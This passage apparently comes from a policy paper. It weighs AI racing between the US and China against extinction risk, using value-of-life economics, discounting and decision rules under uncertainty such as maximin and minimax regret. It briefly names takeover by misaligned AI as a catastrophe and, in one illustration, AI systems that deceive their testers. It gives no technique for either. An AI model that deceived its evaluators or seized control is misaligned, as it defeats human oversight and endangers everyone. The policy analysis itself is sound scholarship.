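Supporters of racing often reply that the winner could use its lead to solve the alignment problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Alignment by itself prevents only one of these, a takeover by misaligned AI. The other four are deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want.

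Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five catastrophes has an independent 3% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. If racing doubled each chance to 6%, the chance of at least one would rise to about 27%. Not all of these catastrophes would cause extinction, but a country that won the race would still be exposed to them.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation. A test that reveals a dangerous model helps only if the developer is willing to stop, which is less likely when stopping means losing the race. Treaties, laws and public debate are also hard to speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it unrealistic to be certain that a rival will race whatever happens, so they do not say what a country should do in that case.

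Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win, and that it may not be the one that started the race. They also question Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win first and then oversee an international safety regime. The plan depends on China not attacking beforehand, and on the United States then being able to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It also depends on the American government wanting such a regime, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

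### Whether a Chinese lead would make extinction more likely

Misaligned AI would be as dangerous if it were built in China as if it were built in the United States. A Chinese lead would raise the risk of extinction if Chinese developers and officials were less careful than American ones, or if China's move into the lead made the race more reckless.

The American record is mixed. Outsiders can check some of what one leading laboratory does, because METR has access to Anthropic's internal data, and employees such as Coxon and Hubinger have been able to warn the public. But Congress has not passed any of the three main bills on frontier AI. Rendall and colleagues note that a government cost-cutting drive in early 2025 targeted most federal employees who worked on AI, including those working on its safety.

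The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, names loss of control as a risk, Nicolas Miailhe of the group AI Safety Connect told 张 (2026) in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that safety should be the top priority because people may be unable to understand or control superintelligence.

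Official documents are better evidence of a government's worries than of what its laboratories do. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model suggests that worry about loss of control has not kept Chinese companies from risky research, though American companies also use AI to improve AI. The best Chinese models are open-weight, so a developer that discovers a danger after release can't take the model back. But the Chinese government could probably order its companies to stop more quickly than the American government could. It might be slower to hear of a problem, though, since employees there take a greater risk when they criticize their company or the state in public.

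None of this shows that either country is much safer than the other. How closely they compete may matter more, because the least cautious developer can determine the outcome for everyone. The earlier break-even example assumed a 15% risk of extinction if the rival leads and a 10% risk if the home country leads without regulation. If both risks were 10%, the break-even value of G would rise from 0.27 to 0.31, making the safety rule somewhat easier to justify.

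## Putting extinction and strategic defeat on one scale

The break-even test does not specify how bad a rival's lead would be compared with extinction. If extinction counts as 1, the strategic loss G is usually less than 1. The safety rule in the earlier example was worthwhile as long as G stayed below 0.27. A person for whom G is 0.1 would be indifferent between living under a rival's lead for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of avoiding both dangers.

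A government can set G in four main ways: by putting a money value on lives, counting future generations, counting only people alive today, or asking which danger people would rather face. These methods give values from about 0.01 to more than 1.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments already compare deaths with other losses when they decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. They use the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer such figures from the extra pay in dangerous jobs and from purchases of smoke alarms and bike helmets. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's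 main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) values each life at a round $10 million when assessing extinction from AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death, and with it the loss of 40 or more years of life, is then worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, spreading that sum over the period amounts to 5–10% of income a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of annual output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

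At $10 million a life, a G of 0.27 corresponds to a loss of $2.7 million per person. Converting this into lost consumption requires valuing the last dollars a person gives up, which pay for food, more than the first, which pay for holidays. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, or $2.2 million over 40 years. If every lost dollar counted equally, losing all of that consumption would be a smaller loss than $2.7 million, even though a person who consumed nothing would die.

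### How the curvature of utility changes the ratio

Economists handle this with a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. Its curvature, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the function

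u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is consumption, death has a value of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. (At γ = 1, log c replaces the second term.) Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption to an average American. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, the function becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Well-being is 6 today, and halving consumption lowers it to 5. This loss of 1 is one sixth of the loss from death, so G is about 0.17.

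The next table applies the same function to falls in consumption that last for the rest of a person's life.

| Fall in consumption | G at γ = 1 | G at γ = 2 | G at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

A value above 1 means that, under the formula, such extreme poverty is worse than death. A lasting 10% fall in consumption would be a severe economic defeat, but it is only about 2% as bad as death at any of these curvatures. Consumption would have to fall by 80% at γ = 1, 62% at γ = 2 or 51% at γ = 3 for G to reach 0.27. An ordinary economic defeat therefore can't justify rejecting the earlier rule. Someone who puts G above 0.27 must expect war, coercion or repression, or think the country would miss out on something more valuable than income.

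Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, get a similar result with a different method. They assume a life is worth seven times lifetime consumption and find that, at γ = 2, a death is as bad as an 88% fall in consumption. War deaths don't need this conversion, so if a rival's lead caused a war that killed 5% of a country's people, the deaths alone would add 0.05 to G.

They also warn that the value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks. People would probably pay far more to avoid certain death. If so, the method understates how bad extinction is and makes G too large.

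### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In the simplest version of Jones's model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using AI as long as the growth is worth more than the lives at risk, which is true until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption (10% divided by 1%). A year of life is worth six years of consumption today, and that figure rises as people get richer.

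In Jones's model with log utility, the value of a year of life rises slowly relative to annual consumption. At a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should use AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a 1 − e^(−0.4) = 33% chance of extinction. At γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5. This is below the initial value of a year of life, which is six times annual consumption, so society should not use this AI at all. Jones chose both annual risks only for illustration.

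In a second version, the risk comes once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for AI's benefits.

| Curvature | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

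At γ = 2, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk, because well-being is already 6 and can never exceed 7. Longer life is worth more because its value doesn't diminish in the same way, and because it directly offsets the risk of death.

These limits are also values of G. If a country should accept at most a 4.9% risk of extinction to get AI's benefits, going without them is 4.9% as bad as extinction. At γ = 2, missing the growth alone would not justify rejecting the earlier rule, but missing both the growth and a doubling of life expectancy would barely justify it. That is an upper limit on the economic part of strategic loss, because a country that falls behind can usually buy its rival's medicines.

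According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, one weakness is that γ describes both how people spread their consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, though there is no reason why one number should fit both. The decision to deploy AI may also rest with a few people who are unusually willing to take risks. A low γ might then predict their behavior well without being a good guide to policy.

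In a later paper, Jones calculates how much to spend on reducing the risk. In his model, a person divides income between consumption and safety, and should shift money to safety until another dollar would do equal good in either use. Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction over about a decade. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one year's output would remove half of that removable part. With γ fixed at 2 and no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

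The result depends heavily on the inputs. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life cuts the best level of spending to 8.3% of output. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs. In a third of them the best level was zero, typically because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it, but the average across all the simulations was still 8.1%.

### Counting future generations

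The amount people would pay for their own survival doesn't account for everyone who might live later. Ord and MacAskill stress that extinction could prevent trillions of lives. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay in technological progress could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In a 2004 book on catastrophes, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid extinction.

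Counting future people increases the loss from extinction, but it increases the loss from a rival's lead only if the lead lasts. The size of either increase depends on the discount rate, the annual percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of future benefits. At 3% a year, a benefit in 100 years is worth one nineteenth as much as the same benefit today, and a benefit in 500 years is worth less than a two-millionth as much.

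Suppose that domination by a rival makes life 30% worse for 40 years and then ends, and that life would otherwise stay equally good forever. At a 3% discount rate, those 40 years account for 69% of the future's discounted value, so G is 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.21. At a 0.1% rate, they account for about 4% of it, and G falls to 0.01. If the domination never ended, G would be 0.3 at either rate.

US regulators have traditionally used discount rates of 3% and 7%. Their two main reasons for discounting are that money could earn a return elsewhere and that people prefer benefits sooner. The second reason is hard to defend across generations. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that caring less about well-being merely because it comes later is a failure of imagination. Analysts who agree with him may still discount because humanity might die out from some other cause, or because later people will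 be richer and need an extra dollar less.

Giving the future more weight doesn't always favor caution. In Jones's model with unlimited consumption and γ = 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. The 91% figure depends on a discount rate so low that a small fall in mortality makes the future almost infinitely valuable, so it is better evidence of how sensitive the model is than of what a government should do.

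Shulman and Thornley object that an argument from future generations would demand too much of people today. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization. Voters would not accept this, and many people reject the premise anyway. But even a modest concern for the future makes a large difference in Jones's model. If future people count as one additional generation the size of today's population, the best spending on safety rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of output.

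### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people alive today, without counting future people. Everyone alive today will die without a medical revolution, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. If it kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, average remaining life would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

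The 97% figure is based on average life expectancy, which would still rise at a risk of 90% even though everyone would probably die. Bostrom allows for people who value their first extra decades more than their last, and this makes his model somewhat more cautious.

Delay also causes deaths in this model. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of humanity. If superintelligence would have prevented all these deaths, a one-year delay causes as many expected deaths as a 0.75% chance of extinction. The rule in the earlier example lowered the chance of extinction by 2.3 percentage points, so a delay of about three years would cancel that benefit.

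Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety work reduces the danger. With a starting risk of 20%, Bostrom's basic formula gives these delays:

| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Delaying AI isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime if safety work progresses slowly, and a long delay is unnecessary if it progresses very quickly. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favors developing it quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on this pause, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

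Under Bostrom's assumptions, G also depends on whether a rival would share its medicine. If it would, most people alive today would gain about as much from the rival's superintelligence as from their own country's. If the rival never shared it, they would lose 1,360 of 1,400 years of life, and G would be about 0.97.

The blogger haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the model does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by becoming a permanent ban. The 1,400-year figure is speculative, and the case for haste is much weaker without it.

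### What people say they prefer

A government could also ask its citizens how much risk of extinction they would accept to avoid a rival's domination. The most extreme answer is the Cold War slogan "better dead than red", which opponents of nuclear weapons reversed to "better red than dead". The original slogan implies that G is at least 1, so even certain extinction is no worse than communist rule. Anyone who applied it to AI would reject the earlier safety rule, because the rule makes extinction less likely but raises the chance of either extinction or life under a rival's lead from 28% to 34%.

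Few people who lived under communism behaved as if it were worse than death. Some risked their lives to cross the Berlin Wall. A person who accepts a 5% chance of dying to escape shows that, for them, staying is at least 5% as bad as death. But most people stayed and went on with their lives, and many outlived the Soviet Union, which they could not have done if humanity had gone extinct.

The slogan also obscures the difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for everyone. A soldier can decide to die rather than surrender, but a government that risks extinction also makes that choice for children, its opponents at home and people in countries outside the rivalry.

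Surveys could give a more moderate figure, but people have no experience of either outcome. Their answers can also be hard to interpret. National security leaders told the Institute for Security and Technology the level of risk at which they would stop pushing for US leadership. A threshold of 10% implies a G of 0.1 only if the respondent assumes that stopping would remove the danger and that a rival would then certainly lead. Someone who expects the rival to build equally dangerous AI might give a high threshold even if they care little about the lead itself.

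Stated preferences still matter in a democracy, because citizens have to live with the policy. These preferences are better evidence of how much people value freedom than of how likely a rival's lead is to destroy it.

### Why permanent tyranny narrows the ratio

Shulman and Thornley use Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction does this, but so could a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. People would survive but could never build a better society. On this definition, the worst form of strategic defeat belongs in the same category as extinction.

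A permanent tyranny could still be less bad than extinction, because life under it could contain friendship, love and ordinary pleasures. In that case G might be 0.3 or 0.5. If most lives were so miserable that nonexistence would be better, G would be above 1. Counting future people makes a temporary defeat look trivial next to extinction, because extinction lasts so much longer. It does not reduce the relative weight of a permanent defeat, which would also affect all future generations.

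Suppose that humanity could last 10,000 years and that domination would halve the value of life. Suppose also that domination has a 10% chance of becoming permanent and otherwise ends after 100 years. With no discounting, G = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.055, and almost all of this comes from the permanent case. For G to reach 0.27, the chance of permanence would have to be about 54%.

Extinction-level risk already includes a takeover in which AI rules forever and people survive. It would be inconsistent to treat that outcome as equivalent to extinction but permanent rule by a human dictator as a minor loss. Someone could argue that a human dictator would probably share more human values, but that argument would have to rest on how people would live under each ruler, not on who won the race.

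Most dictatorships have ended in foreign defeat, revolt, or a struggle after the ruler's death. A permanent one would have to prevent all three everywhere. The home country's own leaders could also use AI to stay in power, so the risk of permanent tyranny counts in favor of keeping the lead only to the extent that it is higher if a rival wins than if the home country does.

### Whose losses count

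Part of one country's strategic loss is another country's gain. If a Chinese company takes export orders from an American one, Americans lose income and Chinese workers gain it. A national regulator counts only the loss, while an impartial one counts both. Nobody gains from extinction, so counting everyone's gains and losses usually lowers G.

Suppose a Chinese lead would be 0.4 times as bad for each American as dying. A regulator who counts only Americans would set G at 0.4 and reject the earlier rule. An impartial regulator would average the loss over all 8.2 billion people. If only the 330 million Americans were worse off, the average loss would be 0.4 × 0.33/8.2 = 0.016, and a gain of 0.1 for each of China's 1.4 billion people would more than cancel it. The impartial regulator would adopt the rule.

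The two would agree if the Chinese lead harmed everyone outside China equally. With a loss of 0.4 for 6.8 billion people and the same gain for the Chinese, the worldwide G would be 0.31, which is still too high for the rule. An impartial view therefore does not always favor restraint, because it gives full weight to a tyranny that would oppress most of the world, even though it gives little to one country's loss of status.

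Circular A-4 tells US agencies to focus on effects on American citizens and residents. Shulman and Thornley show that these effects alone justify large spending on safety. They consider a set of measures against AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They estimate that the measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save an expected 181,500 American lives.

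At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting the benefit at 7% for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. If the same reduction in risk cost $1 trillion, the United States would not pay for it alone, but a coalition of countries might share the cost and all benefit. A national regulator can therefore do too little about extinction even if it ignores its rivals, because most of the lives it would save are abroad.

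Income also affects how much risk a person should accept. In Jones's model at γ = 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to the average American but only two and a half to someone who consumes half as much. The poorer person has more to gain from growth and should accept more risk to get it. Bostrom similarly expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence. A regulator in Washington might therefore be more cautious than is best for a villager in Malawi who has no say in the decision.

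### When a tiny chance outweighs everything else

Counting trillions of future people creates another problem. If extinction would prevent 10 trillion lives, a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it saves 10,000 lives on average, so by expected loss it is better than a policy certain to save 9,000 people. If the future population were larger, an even smaller chance would be enough, and almost any claim about extinction would outweigh every likelier harm, including domination by a rival.

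Philosophers call the willingness to accept such trades fanaticism. Bostrom illustrated the problem with an unarmed mugger who promises the philosopher Pascal an enormous reward for his wallet. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can promise enough to make paying look worthwhile.

The argument for accepting fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Saving a million people with a probability of 99% seems better than saving a thousand for certain. Saving a billion with a probability just over 98% seems better again. Each step multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by a thousand. After 2,000 steps, the probability is about two in a billion, and if every step is an improvement, this gamble is better than saving a thousand people for certain. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that this conclusion is hard to avoid. Anyone who rejects it must say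 that at some step a slight loss of probability outweighs any number of extra lives, or that a series of improvements can end in something worse.

Critics think the conclusion is so absurd that one of these steps must be wrong. They also point out that nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, or even be sure that a policy with such a small effect helps rather than harms. One solution is to cap the value of any outcome, much as Jones's function caps the value of consumption. Another is to ignore very small probabilities, but if 10,000 laboratories each ignored a one-in-two-million chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 0.5%.

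These objections are much weaker when applied to the probabilities people give for AI. Even the skeptical superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is millions of times larger than one in a billion. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and conclude that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

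A single safety rule may change the risk by much less than these figures. But a rule that reduced it by 0.01 percentage points would still prevent a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, a size of risk that regulators routinely value, so the case for it doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. For a minor reporting rule that might change the risk by only one in ten million, the worry about tiny probabilities applies again, and a government would do better to judge the rule by its ordinary benefits.

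Supporters of racing can make the same mistake. Even a tiny chance that a rival establishes a tyranny lasting a million years becomes an enormous expected loss. Any limit an analyst places on such arguments has to apply to both dangers. Some decision rules avoid the problem by not using probabilities.

### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Governments draw on the same resources to protect against many dangers. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be wrong to prevent every catastrophe, even when preventing each one would be worth the cost on its own.

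In their example, each of two catastrophes will certainly halve future consumption unless society prevents it. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and in the future. Consumption is 1 today, and γ is 2. Welfare is minus the sum of 1/c for the two periods, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Consumption today | Future consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
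| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe, and preventing each would cost 35%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But paying for one leaves society poorer, which makes further sacrifices more painful. It would then give up only 33% of its remaining consumption to prevent the other, less than the 35% required, so the best policy is to prevent one and accept the other.

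A government has to compare whole combinations of policies, because starting with the worst danger and working down the list can lead to the wrong choice. Martin and Pindyck give a case with three catastrophes in which preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, yet the best choice is to prevent only the other two.

A technological lead is a limited resource. A country that is six months ahead might reasonably spend four months on safety tests, or four months on rebuilding its laboratories' security, but doing both in turn would put it two months behind. The two dangers may also call for the same money or staff. An agency could be right that extinction risk justifies a safety rule, and a defense ministry could be right that the risk of strategic loss justifies a crash program, but the country may not have the resources for both.

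In the example, the second catastrophe makes preventing the first more valuable, because a poorer society needs its remaining consumption more. A second risk of extinction instead makes reducing the first less valuable. Cutting the risk of extinction from AI from 10% to 5% raises humanity's chance of survival by 5 percentage points if AI is the only threat, but by only 2.5 points if there is also an independent 50% chance that something else kills everyone.

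## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Expected loss works best when people know the odds, as a roulette player does. A government deciding on an AI safety rule doesn't know them, and the experts it might ask give estimates from nearly 0% to 99%. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that these situations differ in kind. He used "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't.

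*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) applies the distinction between risk and uncertainty to regulation and mentions AI as a possible case. It adds the idea of bounded uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies within some range. A regulator can treat a range of 1.99% to 2% as practically a known risk, but learns almost nothing from a range of 1% to 99%.

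Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman wrote that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, and on this view their choices reveal those probabilities. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers. An observer could work out probabilities from the dogs' choices, but those probabilities wouldn't be a sound basis for policy. A government that adopts or rejects a safety rule also implicitly bets on the chance of extinction, but that doesn't show the bet is a good one.

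People treat unknown odds differently from known ones. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes a classic experiment with two urns. One holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the other holds both colors in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever color they have to bet on. No estimate of the unknown mix explains this, because anyone who thought that urn held fewer red balls than blue should prefer it when betting on blue. Farber considers such caution reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models of a situation produce completely different results, perhaps neither is right, and averaging them hides that possibility.

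### Two policies in two possible worlds

In this example, a government is considering a safety rule that would raise the rival's chance of leading from 20% to 30% (the numbers are illustrative). It doesn't know whether making advanced AI safe is hard or easy.

If safety is hard, the risk of extinction is 30% if the rival leads and 20% if the home country leads, and the rule cuts the home country's figure to 12%. If safety is easy, the risk is 0.1% whichever country leads, and the rule cuts the home country's figure to 0.05%. Extinction counts as a loss of 1. The table applies the formula from the break-even test to both cases, for two values of the strategic loss G.

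| G | World | Loss without the rule | Loss with the rule | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Safety is hard | 0.234 | 0.195 | Rule, by 0.039 |
| 0.1 | Safety is easy | 0.021 | 0.031 | No rule, by 0.010 |
| 0.5 | Safety is hard | 0.290 | 0.279 | Rule, by 0.011 |
| 0.5 | Safety is easy | 0.101 | 0.151 | No rule, by 0.050 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.234. If safety is easy, almost all the loss comes from the rival's lead, so a rule that makes this lead more likely does more harm than good.

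### Expected loss over a range of beliefs

With G at 0.1, the rule has the lower expected loss if the chance that safety is hard exceeds about 20%. At 20%, both policies have an expected loss of about 0.064, but the choice between them still matters because the rule leads to a lower loss if safety is hard and a higher loss if it isn't.

A government can check whether every credible probability leads to the same choice. If its advisers put the chance that safety is hard anywhere from 30% to 90%, they should all support the rule, and they don't need to agree on a number. This is the break-even test applied to a probability, and Sunstein recommends it when uncertainty is bounded.

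The method doesn't determine a choice if the range of estimates includes the break-even point. Suppose the advisers' estimates run from 5% to 60%. The rule raises the expected loss by 0.007 at 5% and lowers it by 0.020 at 60%. If G is 0.5, however, the break-even point is about 82%, so all of these advisers would reject the rule.

One old suggestion is to treat all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about their probabilities. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary, since ignorance is no reason to believe in equal odds. The answer also depends on how people divide the possibilities. If the two possibilities are that AI safety is hard and that it is not, each gets 50%. If an analyst then splits the hard case in two, one in which AI systems deceive their testers and one in which they improve too fast to test, the chance that safety is hard rises to 67%, although nobody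 has learned anything.

### Maximin and the conditions for using it

Maximin means choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. In the table, the worst case under either policy is the world where safety is hard. Adopting the rule makes that case less bad at both values of G, so a government that follows maximin adopts it. The losses in the easy world don't affect this choice, however large they are.

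The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought that it suits only situations in which people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that maximin secures, and face alternatives that could end in something they can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would choose B. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, because otherwise any imaginable horror could determine policy.

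Whether an AI safety rule meets Rawls's conditions depends mainly on what a country gives up. Sunstein warns that if regulators eliminated the worst cases associated with AI, people would also lose extraordinary gains in wealth and health. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the principle a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive in four situations:

- The worst case is very bad and fairly likely.
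- The worst case is very unlikely but so bad that it still dominates the expected loss.
- The probabilities have "fat tails", so that very bad outcomes may be more likely than merely bad ones.
- Nobody can assign probabilities at all.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may lead to the same choice, so maximin adds little. For the case without probabilities, Sunstein later said that maximin makes most sense when one policy's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following maximin does not mean giving up a great deal. An official can often judge these conditions without knowing the odds.

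With G at 0.1, the example fits these conditions fairly well. The rule improves the worst case by 0.039 and worsens the outcome by 0.010 if safety turns out to be easy. With G at 0.5, it improves the worst case by only 0.011 and worsens the outcome by 0.050 if safety is easy. Maximin still selects the rule, but Sunstein's conditions count against using maximin here.

Economists have also objected that only someone with an infinite dislike of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes people know the odds. If they know that a disaster has a probability of, say, 0.02% to 0.05%, he accepts the objection has force. He also points out that a society that paid to eliminate every uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left for more likely dangers.

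Maximin has a further problem in the AI case if it is applied to single outcomes instead of the table's average losses for each world. The worst outcome under both policies is extinction, so the policies tie, even though one makes extinction considerably less likely.

### Minimax regret

Regret is how much more the chosen policy loses than the best policy would have lost, given how the world turned out. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

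When G is 0.1, adopting the rule leaves a government with a regret of 0.010 if safety is easy, while rejecting it leaves a regret of 0.039 if safety is hard, so the government should adopt the rule. When G is 0.5, the largest regret is 0.050 with the rule and 0.011 without it, so the government should reject the rule, although maximin would favor adopting it. The choice switches from adopting to rejecting at a G of about 0.27.

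The two methods disagree because maximin depends on how bad the worst world is, while minimax regret depends on how much the policy changes the outcome in each world. A country in a terrible situation that it can barely improve has a large worst-case loss but little to regret. This seems a good reason to prefer minimax regret when a rule hardly reduces the risk of extinction.

Minimax regret does not fully avoid probabilities. With two policies and two worlds, it always gives the same answer as giving each world a 50% chance, so anyone who finds equal odds arbitrary should be uneasy about minimax regret too. Adding a new policy can also change which of the old ones has the smaller maximum regret, because the new policy may be the best in some world and so increase the old policies' regret there.

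### Mixed rules

Farber prefers a method that economists call α-maxmin. A government gives a weight of α to a policy's worst case and 1 − α to its best case, then chooses the policy with the lower weighted loss. When α is 1, the method is the same as maximin. At α = 0.5 and G = 0.1, the weighted loss is about 0.128 without the rule and 0.113 with it.

In this example, the rule is better if α is above 20% at the lower value of G, or above 82% at the higher one. These are the same break-even points as before, because the hard world is the worst case under both policies. But α stands for an attitude rather than a belief, so two ministers who know equally little about AI can choose different values without either making a factual mistake.

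The method requires officials to name the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider and to decide how pessimistic to be. Farber likes that politicians and voters can understand these questions, which lets elected officials make the value judgment themselves instead of leaving it hidden in a technical model. The method's weakness is that it ignores the outcomes between these extremes, so a policy that is excellent in one unlikely world and poor in all the others can look better than it should. Farber describes a variant that considers the average of the better-understood outcomes along with the two extremes.

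A more demanding method keeps rough probabilities but gives extra weight to bad worlds. For instance, an analyst could square the loss in each world before averaging. At G = 0.1, the rule would then be better if the chance that safety is hard exceeded about 3%, instead of 20%. At G = 0.5, the threshold would fall from 82% to 67%. Farber notes that this approach works best when people know all the possible models and are unsure only which is right. Few people would claim to know all the possible models for superintelligence.

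### Catastrophe on both sides

All these methods can support caution, but a government also has to decide which risks to be cautious about. Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, objects to the precautionary principle because there are risks on every side. If officials must avoid anything that might lead to disaster, they can neither act nor refrain from acting. A safety rule might let a rival establish a permanent tyranny, but without one, AI might kill everyone.

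In this example, the choice depends heavily on how the worst case is described. Suppose an official assumes that safety is hard and that life under a rival's lead would be as bad as extinction, so that G is 1. The loss is then 0.360 without the rule and 0.384 with it, so an official using maximin would reject the rule. The same is true whenever G is above about 0.66.

Precaution therefore does not favor either side here, but it can still guide a choice if people treat both dangers evenhandedly, as Wiener advised. Farber reports that Sunstein has proposed several strengths of precaution for catastrophic risks. The mildest only requires regulators to take unlikely catastrophes into account. A stronger version has them add a margin of safety, whose size depends on what they must give up for it, and the strongest has them try to eliminate the worst case. The margin of safety suits the AI problem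 best, since a country can gain some protection against extinction without giving up its whole lead.

### Weitzman's fat tails and Nordhaus's criticism

The economist Martin Weitzman found a reason why even the ordinary calculation can fail. A probability distribution has a thin tail if extreme outcomes become rare very quickly, as with human height, and a fat tail if their probability falls more slowly than exponentially.

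Suppose each disaster in a series is ten times as bad as the one before it. If each is also 20 times less likely than the one before, it adds half as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. In the second case, an analyst who ignored disasters above any particular size would miss most of the loss.

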